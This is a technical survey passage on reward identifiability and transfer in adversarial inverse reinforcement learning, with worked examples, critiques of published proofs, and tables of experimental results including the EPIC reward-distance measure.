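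The test for strong identifiability uses a graph with a vertex for every state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. The graph is *coverable* if, from some starting vertex, the agent can reach every vertex in exactly the same number of steps, T0. When every vertex can reach every other, strong identifiability requires a coverable graph, and a coverable graph with a horizon of at least 2T0 guarantees it. Such a graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its cycles have no common factor above 1. A computer can check this in time proportional to the number of arrows. When some vertices cannot reach others, coverability is still sufficient but may not be necessary.

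This condition is much weaker than decomposability. An example from Cao and colleagues has three states, here called X, Y and Z. From X the agent goes to Y or Z, from Z it must go to Y, and from Y it must return to X. No state can reach both X and another state in one step, so with an infinite horizon the observer cannot compare X with the others. But the agent can return to X in two steps or in three, which makes the environment aperiodic. Suppose the reward is state-only and the task lasts for seven visits without discounting.

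| Route | Visits to X | Visits to Y | Visits to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Z Y X Z Y X | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| X Y X Z Y X Y | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| X Y X Y X Y X | 4 | 3 | 0 |

If the last action counts as part of the route, the log-odds of the second route against the first are r(Y) − r(Z), and those of the third against the first are r(X) + r(Y) − 2r(Z). Subtracting the second route's log-odds from the third's gives the missing comparison, r(X) − r(Z).

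The previous section noted that adding a clock to the state breaks decomposability. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, which requires the reward to be the same at every time. Allowing the reward to depend on the clock gives the observer many more unknowns.

They leave random transitions to future work. Cao and colleagues analyze this case and also allow a known reward for the final state. Their first requirement is *full access*, meaning that the agent can be in any state at the last decision. The second is *full action-rank*. For each possible sequence of actions, they list the expected discounted time that the agent spends in each state. The number of linearly independent lists must equal the number of states. Together, the two requirements identify the reward up to a constant. If full access holds but full action-rank does not, the reward remains ambiguous beyond that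 constant.

A deadline helps because only the known final reward remains after the last decision, so the expert's choice there reveals the immediate rewards of the actions up to one additive constant per state. Earlier choices then reveal how these constants compare across states. A horizon of d + 1 decisions is enough if transitions are deterministic, the agent can stay in its starting state, and every state is at most d steps from it. For S, A and B with a "stay" action in S, two decisions are enough.

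A deadline does not help in the noisy example. Every sequence of actions leads to state 3 with probability 0.2 at each step after the start, so the lists of times differ only in how they divide the remaining time between states 1 and 2. The lists have rank 2 instead of 3, so the bonus on state 3 still cannot be recovered.

In its usual form, AIRL cannot use these results, because it learns a single policy for all times and g and h do not depend on time. The observer also needs an expert who knows the deadline and plans for it, and many recordings that run up to the deadline. Kim and colleagues' practical advice applies more widely. They suggest that an experimenter trying to infer what a mouse in a maze wants should design the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is.

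### Why the discriminator has no exact optimum

When the rank condition holds, the expert's policy determines the reward. AIRL may still fail to find that reward because of the form of its discriminator.

Once the learner matches the expert, a perfect discriminator outputs 0.5 for every transition. AIRL's discriminator looks at the current state, the action and the next state, so this requires

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = log π(a|s)

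for every s' that can follow action a in state s. The right side does not depend on s', so h must be equal at all the possible outcomes of an action. And if two actions in the same state share even one possible outcome, the left side is the same for both at that outcome, so the expert must take the two actions equally often.

The noisy example violates both requirements. Either action can lead to any state, so h would have to be constant, and then the expert would have to choose a and b with equal probability. It actually chooses them with probabilities 0.858 and 0.142. No choice of g and h gives the perfect discriminator, with or without action c. Theorem C.1 assumes that AIRL reaches this optimum, so it does not apply to such environments.

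The problem comes from restricting g to the state. If g can also depend on the action, the entangled solution, g = log π with h = 0, fits perfectly no matter how random the transitions are. Someone who only wants to imitate the expert in the source environment can therefore safely use an action-dependent g.

### A single-sample estimate of the advantage

Fu and colleagues suggest that in random environments, f(s,a,s') can be seen as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. This is correct on average, because if g is the true reward and h is the true value function, the average of f over next states is r(s) + γE[V(s')] − V(s), which is the advantage.

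The policy update in AIRL depends only on this average. The learner maximises an expected sum of rewards, so random errors in f cancel out if they average zero for each action. But the discriminator is trained with a logistic loss, which is not linear in f, so the penalty for a confident wrong answer on one transition is not offset on another.

In the noisy example, with the true g and h, f is about 4.35 whenever the agent lands in state 1 and −4.65 whenever it lands elsewhere. These values average −0.153 after action a and −1.953 after b, which are the correct advantages. But after action a, the discriminator outputs 0.989 if the agent lands in state 1 and 0.011 if it doesn't. When the learner matches the expert, a transition with either outcome is equally likely to have come from the learner or the expert, so the best output is 0.5 in both cases. The discriminator's near-certain outputs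 give an average loss of about 2.2 per transition, compared with 0.69 for an output of 0.5 everywhere.

Training therefore moves away from the true reward. The best g and h for a learner that matches the expert have a loss of 0.74, and they make g(1) only 0.23 higher than g(2), while the true gap is 10. Near an output of 0.5, the logistic loss behaves like a squared error, and the average squared error of f includes the variance of γh(s') over the outcomes of each action. The discriminator can reduce this variance only by making h more similar across states, which in this example also makes g more similar.

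The flattened reward also moves the learner away from the expert's policy, even if the learner starts there, because a soft-optimal agent with a reward gap of 0.23 would take action a with probability 0.51. With unlimited data, the discriminator and the learner both stop changing when the learner takes action a about 53% of the time and the gap between g(1) and g(2) is about 0.7. AIRL would therefore fail here both to recover the reward and to imitate the expert.

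The noisy example is deliberately harsh, because chance affects the next state much more than the agent's choice does. If a robot's motors are only slightly unreliable, h varies little over the outcomes of one action, and the error can be small. Fu and colleagues also report a success that their theorem may not cover: AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward in a task with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. Their method of computing policies in that task requires the transition matrix, and a program that has the matrix can also average h over next states, which removes the problem.

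### Putting a transition model into the shaping term

The averaged form is

f(s,a) = g(s) + γE[h(s')|s,a] − h(s).

With the true reward and value function, this f equals log π(a|s), so the discriminator can again be perfect. At that optimum, Cao and colleagues' formula shows that g explains the expert's behavior and h is the soft value function for g. If D has rank |S| − 1, g must be the true reward plus a constant. The averaged form therefore extends Theorem C.1 to random environments when the transition probabilities are exact, with the rank condition replacing the linked-states condition.

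In most applications, the program has to learn the transition probabilities. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, train a group of neural networks to predict the next state and use them to compute the average of h. The program updates these networks in every round, along with the discriminator and the policy. It also uses them to generate artificial experience, so it needs fewer real steps.

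Their reward term depends on both the state and the action, so the entangled solution is still possible and the method does not guarantee a transferable reward. To get one, a designer would have to make g depend only on the state again and check the rank condition.

Zhan and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the learned model. If the predicted next-state probabilities are within ε of the true ones in total variation, then for every reward that explains the expert under the true dynamics, some reward that explains it under the learned dynamics differs from it by at most

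γ/(1 − γ) × |S| × ε × R_max,

where R_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9, three states, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 10, the bound is 2.7. With 1,000 states it is 900, far more than the largest difference possible between two rewards in that range, and for a robot with continuous states it is infinite. It also shows only that a nearby reward exists among the many that fit, and not that training will find it.

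Their experiments used five simulated control tasks, with random noise added at each step. On the three harder tasks, they gave AIRL ten million steps of experience and their own method one million.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Expert | AIRL | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d with noise, 10 | 3,109 | 1,171 | 2,509 |
| Walker2d with noise, 1,000 | 3,269 | 3,051 | 3,498 |
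| HalfCheetah with noise, 10 | 1,567 | 464 | 889 |
| HalfCheetah with noise, 1,000 | 1,114 | 709 | 1,163 |
| HalfCheetah without noise, 1,000 | 13,499 | 3,238 | 6,510 |

The new method did better than AIRL in all of these, most clearly on Walker2d with few demonstrations. It also did better on two Atari games whose controls sometimes repeat the previous action at random. In Battle Zone it scored 14,400, compared with 1,200 for a version of AIRL adapted to images and 22,300 for the expert.

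The shaping term is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. In the last row of the table, where there is no noise, averaging over next states makes no difference if the model is accurate, yet the new method still scored twice as high as AIRL. Its artificial experience and its reuse of old data probably explain part of the gap. When Zhan and colleagues tested the components separately, they found that both the model-based training and the new shaping term contributed. All the scores measure imitation in the environment where the program learned the reward, so they do not show whether the reward would still work under new dynamics.

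## The claim that large environments satisfy the condition automatically

The rank condition is hard to check with estimated transition probabilities. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that designers need not worry about such conditions, because almost every large environment allows AIRL to recover a state-only reward up to a constant. They attribute poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains AIRL's learner. Their proof about large environments is mistaken, though a weaker result holds. Their experiments suggest that the choice of algorithm does matter.

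Much of this work first appeared in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same rank test and training method but explains the algorithm's effect differently. Yangchun Zhang, the first author of both papers, withdrew the earlier paper on 27 October 2024, about two weeks after the date on the newer one.

### A rank test on the expert's transitions

The test uses the matrix P, which describes how an agent moves if it follows the expert's policy. Its entry for states s and s' is the average of T(s'|s,a) over the expert's choice of action:

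P(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) T(s'|s,a).

Zhang and colleagues require that P − I have rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix. They present this as a clearer form of Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition.

Their proof starts from the equation that relates two state-only rewards, r and r', that both explain the expert. Apart from a change of sign, it uses the same u as before, the difference between the two soft value functions. Write b(s) for r'(s) − r(s). Then b(s) = u(s) − γE[u(s')|s,a] for every action a, and averaging over the expert's actions gives

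(I − γP)u = b.

Zhang and colleagues next consider the equation (I − γP)u = 0. If I − γP has rank |S| − 1, the equation has one free variable, and its solutions approach the constant functions as γ approaches 1. They conclude that u, and therefore b, is constant.

To show that large environments pass the test, Zhang and colleagues treat the unknown P as random. For each row of P, they draw |S| independent numbers from an exponential distribution and divide them by their sum, which makes every list of next-state probabilities equally likely. They then use random matrix theory to show that one singular value of P − I is zero and that the others approach 1 as the number of states grows, differing from it by at most order |S|^(−1/4). Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with this result. They conclude that decomposability was "merely a technical assumption".

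### Where the proof fails

The proof is short enough to check by hand, and the objections here come from doing so, not from a published critique.

The main error is solving the equation with zero on the right side. That side is b, the unknown error in the learned reward, so setting it to zero assumes that the learned reward is already correct.

The premise about the rank is also never true when γ is below 1. Suppose that γPu = u, and let M be the largest absolute value among the entries of u. Every entry of Pu is an average of entries of u, so no entry of γPu exceeds γM in absolute value. Hence M ≤ γM, which forces M to be zero. The matrix I − γP therefore has full rank, even when γ is 0.9999. The equation has exactly one solution u for *every* b, so the averaged equation excludes no wrong reward.

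Averaging over actions discards the information needed to derive the correct condition on the action-difference matrix D. Each state starts with one equation per action, and the condition comes from the differences between these equations. Averaging leaves only one equation per state, so there are no differences to take.

The newer paper also defines the optimal policy as always taking the action with the highest Q-value, and says that two such policies agree only if their Q-functions differ by a function of the state. This claim holds for soft-optimal policies but not under the paper's definition, because doubling a Q-function leaves its best action unchanged.

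The rank of P − I depends on where the agent can end up. It is |S| − 1 exactly when the environment has a single closed set, meaning a set of states that the agent can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. The original three-state example meets this condition, because S, A and B can all reach one another, but the expert's behaviour there does not identify the reward.

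### One matrix, two environments

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers a matrix that is supposed to show why the new test is better than decomposability:

| | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| from state 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| from state 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three states are linked, since state 2 can reach each of them, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2. The paper concludes that AIRL cannot extract a transferable reward from such an environment.

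That depends on the actions behind the matrix. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere and each state has three actions. In states 1 and 3, every action leaves the agent where it is. In state 2, one action leads to state 1, one stays, and one leads to state 3. All states then have the same soft value, the expert chooses each action with equal probability, and P is the matrix above. Any other state-only reward that explains this expert must also give the three states equal values, which makes it constant. The reward is therefore identified, even though the environment fails the proposed test.

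If each action in state 2 instead led to a random state, with probability 1/3 for each, the expert would still choose evenly and P would be the same, but the expert's choices would no longer affect anything. Every state-only reward would produce this behaviour. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in state 3 would change the expert's log-odds by 9 in the original version, but not here.

The two environments have the same P and the same expert policy, but the reward is identifiable in only one of them. Therefore, no condition on P alone can determine whether AIRL can recover a reward.

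| Environment | P − I has rank \|S\| − 1 | Reward identified up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| S, A and B | yes | no |
| S, A and B, with "stay" in S | yes | yes |
| Chessboard grid without "stay" | yes | no |
| Matrix above, actions in state 2 lead to different states | no | yes |
| Matrix above, actions in state 2 all do the same | no | no |

### What random dynamics do guarantee

The random model of P does not include actions, so it also covers an environment with only one action. That environment passes the test, but it reveals nothing about the reward because the expert never makes a choice. Random matrix theory is also not needed to show that P − I has rank |S| − 1 in this model. With probability 1 every entry of P is positive, so every state can reach every other in one step, and the rank is |S| − 1 in an environment of any size.

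Drawing the next-state probabilities separately for each action would correct the argument. If there are at least two actions and the draws are independent, D has at least |S| random rows. Each row sums to zero, so the rows can span at most |S| − 1 dimensions, and with probability 1 they span exactly that many. Part of Zhang and colleagues' claim therefore holds, because densely random dynamics with two or more actions do satisfy the correct rank condition.

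Most environments that people care about are sparse and structured, unlike the random model. In a maze with 2,500 cells and four moves, an agent can reach at most five cells in one step, counting its own, whereas the random model lets it jump to any of the 2,500. Zhang and colleagues extend their theorem to environments with obstacles by setting part of a row of P to zero, but only a few rows can have such zeros, and the remaining entries must still cover a fixed share of all states. In a real maze, nearly every entry of every row is zero. In their maze simulations, the singular values move away from 1 as the barriers get wider. They attribute this to having too many affected rows and leave the general case to future work. Structure also caused the earlier failures. Chessboards, corridors, clocks and weather stay unidentifiable however many states they have, because their dynamics contain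 exact zeros and equalities, which have probability zero under a continuous random model.

Large environments have another problem even when the dynamics are random. With 900 states, each entry of a random row is around 1/900, so averaging u over any row gives nearly the plain average of u over all states. This is why the singular values of P − I are close to 1. It also means that every action has nearly the same effect, since the entries of D are also of order 1/|S|.

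Suppose there are two actions, γ is 0.9, and the true reward varies between states with a standard deviation of 1. The expert's log-odds in a typical state are about 0.9 × √(2/|S|). With 900 states this is 0.042, so the expert takes the better action about 51% of the time. With 2,500 states it is 0.025. For the sampling error to be as small as the log-odds, an observer needs about 2,200 visits to each state in the first case and 6,200 in the second, or about 2 million and 15 million recorded steps in total. Some patterns of reward are much harder to detect than the typical one.

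*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that earlier guarantees of transfer assume full access to the expert's policy. In a large random environment, the guarantees depend mostly on that assumption, because the exact rank can satisfy the condition even when no realistic set of demonstrations determines the reward.

### Different algorithms for learning and reusing the reward

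Both papers propose a method called PPO-AIRL + SAC, which uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train AIRL's learner while learning the reward in the source environment, and soft actor-critic (SAC) to train a new agent on that reward in the target. PPO is an on-policy method, so it collects experience with its current policy, makes a limited update and then collects fresh experience. SAC is off-policy, which means that it stores old experience and keeps learning from it. SAC also adds an entropy bonus with weight α.

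Zhang and colleagues compare all four pairings of the two algorithms in five transfer tests, with five random seeds for each.

| Source | Target | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze-Right | PointMaze-Left | position of the barrier |
| PointMaze-Right | PointMaze-Multi | more barriers |
| PointMaze-Double | PointMaze-Multi | more barriers |
| Ant | Ant-Disabled | some legs disabled |
| Ant | Ant-Lengthened | legs twice as long |

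The first and fourth rows repeat Fu and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues also include OPIRL, an off-policy relative of AIRL, and a policy copied from the expert in the source environment and applied unchanged in the target. For reference, they train one agent with SAC on the true reward. They publish learning curves but no table of final returns, so readers can rank the methods but can't determine the exact differences in return.

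| Algorithm in the source | Algorithm in the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | SAC | best in all five tests, close to training on the true reward |
| PPO | PPO | good from PointMaze-Right to PointMaze-Left, behind PPO with SAC elsewhere |
| SAC | SAC | poor |
| SAC | PPO | poor |

The pairings help to show whether a failure comes from the learned reward or from the algorithm that trains the new agent on it. When the reward comes from PPO-AIRL, training the new agent with SAC instead of PPO improves the result, so the reward was usable and PPO was failing to exploit it. A low transfer score is therefore weak evidence that the reward is wrong. When SAC trains the new agent, a reward learned with PPO works but one learned with SAC does not, which points to a fault in the SAC-learned reward.

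Zhang and colleagues obtained similar results with expert data sets of 10,000 and 1,000,000 samples. The two rewards learned from different source mazes also performed about equally well in PointMaze-Multi. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also tested rewards saved at five random points in source training, between 4 and 5 million steps in the mazes and between 9 and 10 million steps on Ant. Transfer was consistently good, so the result does not depend on choosing a favorable stopping time.

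None of these tests checks the rank claim. Checking it would require two source environments, one that identifies the reward and one that does not, such as a chessboard maze with and without a "stay" action. A reward could also transfer well to all five targets and still be wrong in ways those targets do not expose.

The method reuses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, instead of the reward term g alone, but its description doesn't say which policy π is. If π is the new agent's own policy, this is harmless in principle, since h only adds shaping and −log π only adds entropy. If π is the policy saved from the source environment, the method rewards the agent for avoiding what the expert did. An action that the expert took once in a thousand visits to a state would get a bonus of about 6.9. After perfect training, this reward would be zero everywhere in an unchanged environment,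 and as useless as GAIL's discriminator.

### Why would SAC learn a worse reward?

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* blames SAC's entropy bonus. Its Theorem 1 says that a state-only reward learned with SAC has the form

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s) + γα E[log π(a'|s')],

where f is here an arbitrary function of the state. The last term is −γα times the expected entropy of the expert's next choice. It depends on where the source dynamics lead, so it would spoil transfer.

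The entropy term appears because the proof uses an equation without entropy for the true reward and one with entropy for the learned reward. The proof therefore describes an expert who ignores entropy and a learner who values it. If both have the same entropy bonus, the entropy terms cancel and only shaping is left. AIRL's theory assumes a soft-optimal expert, and the paper's own imitation tests used experts trained with SAC. Using PPO does not remove the entropy bonus, because the learner's reward in AIRL, f − log π, already contains one with weight 1. SAC adds another with weight α, for a total of 1 + α, which would make the learner too random for an f that fits the expert. This mismatch could cause problems, but it is different from the mismatch in the theorem.

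The newer paper instead attributes the problem to high variance. Zhang and colleagues write that an off-policy method learns from actions chosen by an older policy π_b, so it multiplies each update by the importance weight π(a|s)/π_b(a|s). The weight averages 1, but its variance grows as the current policy π diverges from π_b, and the resulting instability would disturb the recovery of the reward. An on-policy method avoids this variance because its weight is always 1.

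Some off-policy methods use importance weights, but standard SAC does not. Its Q-function update uses a stored state, action and next state, and draws the next action from the current policy, so it needs no importance weight. PPO does use a ratio of new to old action probabilities, because it makes several updates on each batch of experience, and it clips the ratio to keep it near 1. The paper's variance formula also requires the weight to be independent of the rest of the update, but both depend on the same state and action.

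The difference between the rewards seems real in these tests, but neither explanation accounts for it. The amount of training might explain it instead. PPO-AIRL trained for 5 million steps in the source mazes and 10 million on Ant, while SAC-AIRL trained for 1.5 million and 3 million. SAC reached the expert's performance sooner, so the discriminator trained for less time and on fewer kinds of mistakes. Fu and colleagues had already found that a reward fitted to a narrow range of learners gives little guidance to an agent that starts from scratch.

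On four simulated robots, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that SAC-AIRL learned faster than PPO-AIRL and came close to the expert. SAC-AIRL was therefore better at imitation, even though its reward transferred worse. The paper also tried TD3, an off-policy algorithm with no entropy bonus. In PointMaze-Right, TD3-AIRL's returns varied widely across ten seeds even in the source environment, which the paper attributes to vanishing gradients. The trial therefore could not show whether removing the entropy bonus restores transfer.

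## Transfer experiments

Most tests of whether an AIRL reward still works after the environment changes use two tasks that Fu and colleagues designed for the original paper. One moves a wall in a maze, and the other disables two legs of a four-legged robot. Fu and colleagues, and later two other groups, trained new agents in the altered maze on both state-only and action-dependent AIRL rewards, and the state-only reward did better each time. In the original test it was almost as good as the true reward, but in the least favourable repeat it closed only about a quarter of the gap to the true reward.

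### Random tabular problems

Fu and colleagues began with problems small enough to check the learned reward state by state. Each had 16 states, four actions and a randomly drawn transition matrix. The agent always started in state 1 and earned a reward of 1 only when it took an action in state 0. One version of AIRL learned 16 rewards, one for each state, and the other learned 64, one for each combination of state and action.

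The state-only reward (16 numbers) matched the true one up to a constant, and the action-dependent reward (64 numbers) came out as a shaped advantage. Fu and colleagues then drew a new transition matrix and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The state-only reward gave the same performance as the true reward. The action-dependent reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random, as one would expect, since it reflected which actions led towards state 0 under the old matrix, and the new matrix was unrelated to the old one.

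The transitions are random, so Theorem C.1 does not cover this success. Densely random dynamics like these almost certainly satisfy the rank condition, but AIRL's usual discriminator still has no exact optimum here, so the result may depend on the program having access to the transition matrix.

A modest number of demonstrations might not be enough, as in larger random environments. If every list of next-state probabilities were equally likely, two actions in the same state would differ by only about 0.08 in their chance of leading to state 0, and an expert at temperature 1 would choose among the four actions almost evenly.

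### A moved wall and two disabled legs

In the maze task, a point mass has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The way round is on the left in the source maze and on the right in the target, so an agent that repeats the expert's route runs into the wall. The second task uses the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to run forwards. For the target environment, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. An intact Ant runs sideways, but the damaged one has to turn to face the way it is going and crawl on its hind legs.

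For each task, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in the source environment and used TRPO to train a new agent on it in the target. They also tried GAN-GCL, which classifies whole trajectories, and ran in the target, without retraining, a policy learned by GAIL. An agent trained on the true reward served as the reference. The scores are means over five runs.

| Method | Reward depends on | Maze, wall moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
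|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, reused | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The comparison between the two AIRL rows matters most, because they use the same method and differ only in what the reward term can depend on. GAN-GCL had already performed poorly in the original environments, so its low scores here don't show whether its rewards are disentangled. The reused GAIL policy had little chance of succeeding, because both tasks are designed so that the old behaviour no longer works.

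In the maze, the state-only reward did almost exactly as well as the true one. On the Ant it reached 41% of the true reward's score. Fu and colleagues describe their transfer results as "optimal or near-optimal", which fits the maze but not the Ant. With the state-only reward, the damaged Ant still learned to turn and crawl, while none of the alternatives moved it forward.

Several things could explain the Ant's shortfall, and the tests don't show which did. Rewards for walking robots usually include a penalty for large actions, and if the Ant's did, no state-only reward could equal the true reward. The learned reward may also have been deficient even for the intact Ant, on which AIRL with a state-only reward scored 1,089 in the imitation tests, 71% of the expert's 1,538. Or the reward may have been adequate and TRPO failed to exploit it.

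The linear reward term also helped AIRL somewhat by ruling out most wrong rewards in advance. In a maze, a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates is always highest somewhere on the boundary, so it can mark a goal only if the goal lies near that point or if the state includes something like the distance to the goal. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well AIRL works with a neural network as its reward term, which many later users have tried.

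### Imitation with 50 demonstrations

Fu and colleagues also compared AIRL with GAIL and GAN-GCL as an imitation method, with no change between training and testing. Each method received 50 demonstrations, and the scores are again means over five runs.

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
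| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state and action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

On a scale where the random policy is 0% and the expert 100%, AIRL with an action-dependent reward scores between 82% and 101%, and GAIL between 89% and 99%. Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible. This result mattered because many researchers at the time assumed that imitating by learning a reward would be less efficient than copying behaviour directly.

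The action-dependent reward performs better than the state-only reward on all four of these tasks but worse on both transfer tasks. A designer who wants a reward to reuse therefore cannot choose one by comparing how well the resulting policies imitate the expert.

### Empowerment-regularised AIRL

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both transfer tests with AIRL as a baseline. They attribute the Ant's shortfall to the missing action penalty. In their videos, the damaged Ant trained on AIRL's state-only reward moves aggressively and sometimes flips over after a few steps, as one would expect when large torques aren't penalized.

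Their own method, EAIRL, learns a reward that depends on the action and replaces the free shaping term h with *empowerment*. The empowerment of a state is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next action and the next state, so it is high where the agent has many distinct options and low in a dead end. EAIRL estimates it by training an extra network to predict the action from the states before and after it. The learner also receives a bonus for empowerment, which is meant to keep it from converging too early on a narrow imitation of the demonstrations.

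In the altered maze, new agents trained on EAIRL's reward scored a mean of −7.01 over five trials, compared with −8.07 for AIRL's state-only reward, −19.3 for its action-dependent reward, and −4.98 for the true reward. On the damaged Ant, the five-trial means were 348 for EAIRL, 176 for state-only AIRL, 46 for action-dependent AIRL, and 433 for the true reward. The standard deviations on the Ant were 43 for EAIRL and 27 for state-only AIRL, so the gap between their means is large compared with the variation between trials.

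The theory gives no reason to expect this success. If EAIRL's discriminator reaches its optimum in a deterministic environment, the learned reward is log π(a|s) − γΦ(s') + Φ(s), where Φ is the empowerment. This is Cao and colleagues' formula with v = Φ. It equals the true reward up to a constant only if Φ equals the expert's soft value up to a constant. Empowerment measures how many options a state offers, which need not be related to how close the state is to the goal.

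The three-state example shows how EAIRL's reward can fail to transfer. In S, two actions lead to two different states, so the empowerment is log 2, or about 0.69. A and B each allow only one move, so their empowerment is 0. EAIRL's reward is then 0.54 for action a, −1.26 for action b, and −0.62 for the return from either A or B. The good and bad states get the same reward, and only the rewards for a and b reflect the expert's preference. If a and b swap destinations, a new agent still prefers a, even though it now leads to the bad state.

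Something other than identification must therefore explain EAIRL's scores. The empowerment bonus may lead the learner to visit more states, which would give the discriminator more varied examples. Qureshi and colleagues attribute part of the gain to letting the reward depend on the action, but AIRL's action-dependent reward did far worse than its state-only one in the same tests. Testing EAIRL with a state-only reward would help separate the effect of the bonus from that of the action-dependent reward.

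State-only rewards did worse in Qureshi and colleagues' imitation tests, which used 20 demonstrations, than in Fu and colleagues' original tests. On Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,826 with an action-dependent reward and 121 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 2,140. On the intact Ant, AIRL scored 646 with the action-dependent reward and 271 with the state-only one, while the expert scored 935. Qureshi and colleagues used a two-layer neural network for the reward where Fu and colleagues used a linear function, but the extra flexibility did not make up for leaving out the action.

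### Measuring the reward itself

As the tests with PPO and SAC showed, a transfer score depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. A faulty reward can also get a good score. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the program learns to rank C above B, with A still first. The agent correctly goes to A every time, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

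They propose a distance between two rewards that needs no new agent, called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step strips out any shaping by replacing a reward R(s,a,s') with

R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',u,x') − R(s,u,x') − γR(x,u,x')],

where the states x and x' and the action u are independent random draws. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the expectation contains the same potentials with opposite signs and they cancel. The formula does not involve the dynamics, and it can evaluate R on steps that are impossible in the source environment, because a different environment may allow them.

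The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two stripped rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for exact opposites.

When both rewards are state-only, the first step reduces R to γ times the reward of the next state, minus a constant. EPIC then correlates the two rewards over the states where the sampled steps end. In the three-state example, the true reward was (0, 1, −1) and the false one was (1, 0.1, −1.9). If the sampled steps end equally often in each state, the correlation is 0.67 and the distance is 0.40. EPIC thus detects an error that no amount of expert data from the source environment would reveal, but it needs the true reward, or a good substitute, for comparison.

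*STARC* (2023), a later framework for such distances, notes that rewards differing only by shaping and positive scaling have an EPIC distance of 0. Scale affects how a soft-optimal agent behaves, so a distance of 0 guarantees slightly less than disentanglement does.

Gleave and colleagues applied EPIC in Fu and colleagues' maze. They compared both kinds of AIRL reward with two rewards learned from more direct evidence, one from numerical reward labels and one from preferences between pairs of trajectories. They computed each distance three times, using transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They also trained new agents on every reward in both the source and target mazes, with nine random seeds.

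| Reward | EPIC distance: random, expert, mixture | Return, source maze | Return, target maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07, 0.10, 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57, 0.52, 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78, 0.93, 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

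Converting the distances back to correlations gives between 0.35 and 0.67 for AIRL's state-only reward, and between −0.20 and −0.73 for the action-dependent one. With shaping removed, the action-dependent reward tends to be high where the true reward is low. The state-only restriction improved the reward, as the theory predicts, but left it far from the true reward. Gleave and colleagues also computed two cruder distances. One correlates the total rewards of whole episodes, and the other measures how close one reward can get to the other through shaping and rescaling. The state-only reward was closer to the true reward in eight of the nine measurements, including those made with EPIC. The exception was the second cruder distance, computed on the expert's transitions.

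In the source maze, AIRL's own learner, which trained alongside the state-only reward, reached a return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of an agent trained on the true reward. A new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward in the same maze reached −27.3. The wall had not moved, so changed dynamics cannot explain the new agent's failure.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is reasonable on the steps the policy takes by the end of training, but not on those an untrained policy takes. Fu and colleagues mixed in samples from earlier rounds, which is meant to counter this weakness. The maze was not too hard for the reinforcement learning algorithm, which did well on the rewards learned from labels and preferences. Those two methods had an easier task because they received information about the true reward and not just about an expert's behaviour.

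A transfer test should also train a new agent on the learned reward in the *source* environment, a control that Fu and colleagues did not report. If that agent also fails, the score in the target environment is weak evidence of how well the reward transfers to new dynamics.

### How far to trust the distance

EPIC distance also depends on which transitions are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that equals the true reward everywhere except near a single state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. A random policy and the expert both rarely go there. On their transitions, Mirage's distance from the true reward is 0.017 and 0.00005, respectively, so a check on the demonstrations alone would have missed the flaw. On the mixture, the distance is 0.397, because the expert policy gets around the wall and the random policy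 then wanders near that state. New agents trained on Mirage scored about −30 in both mazes.

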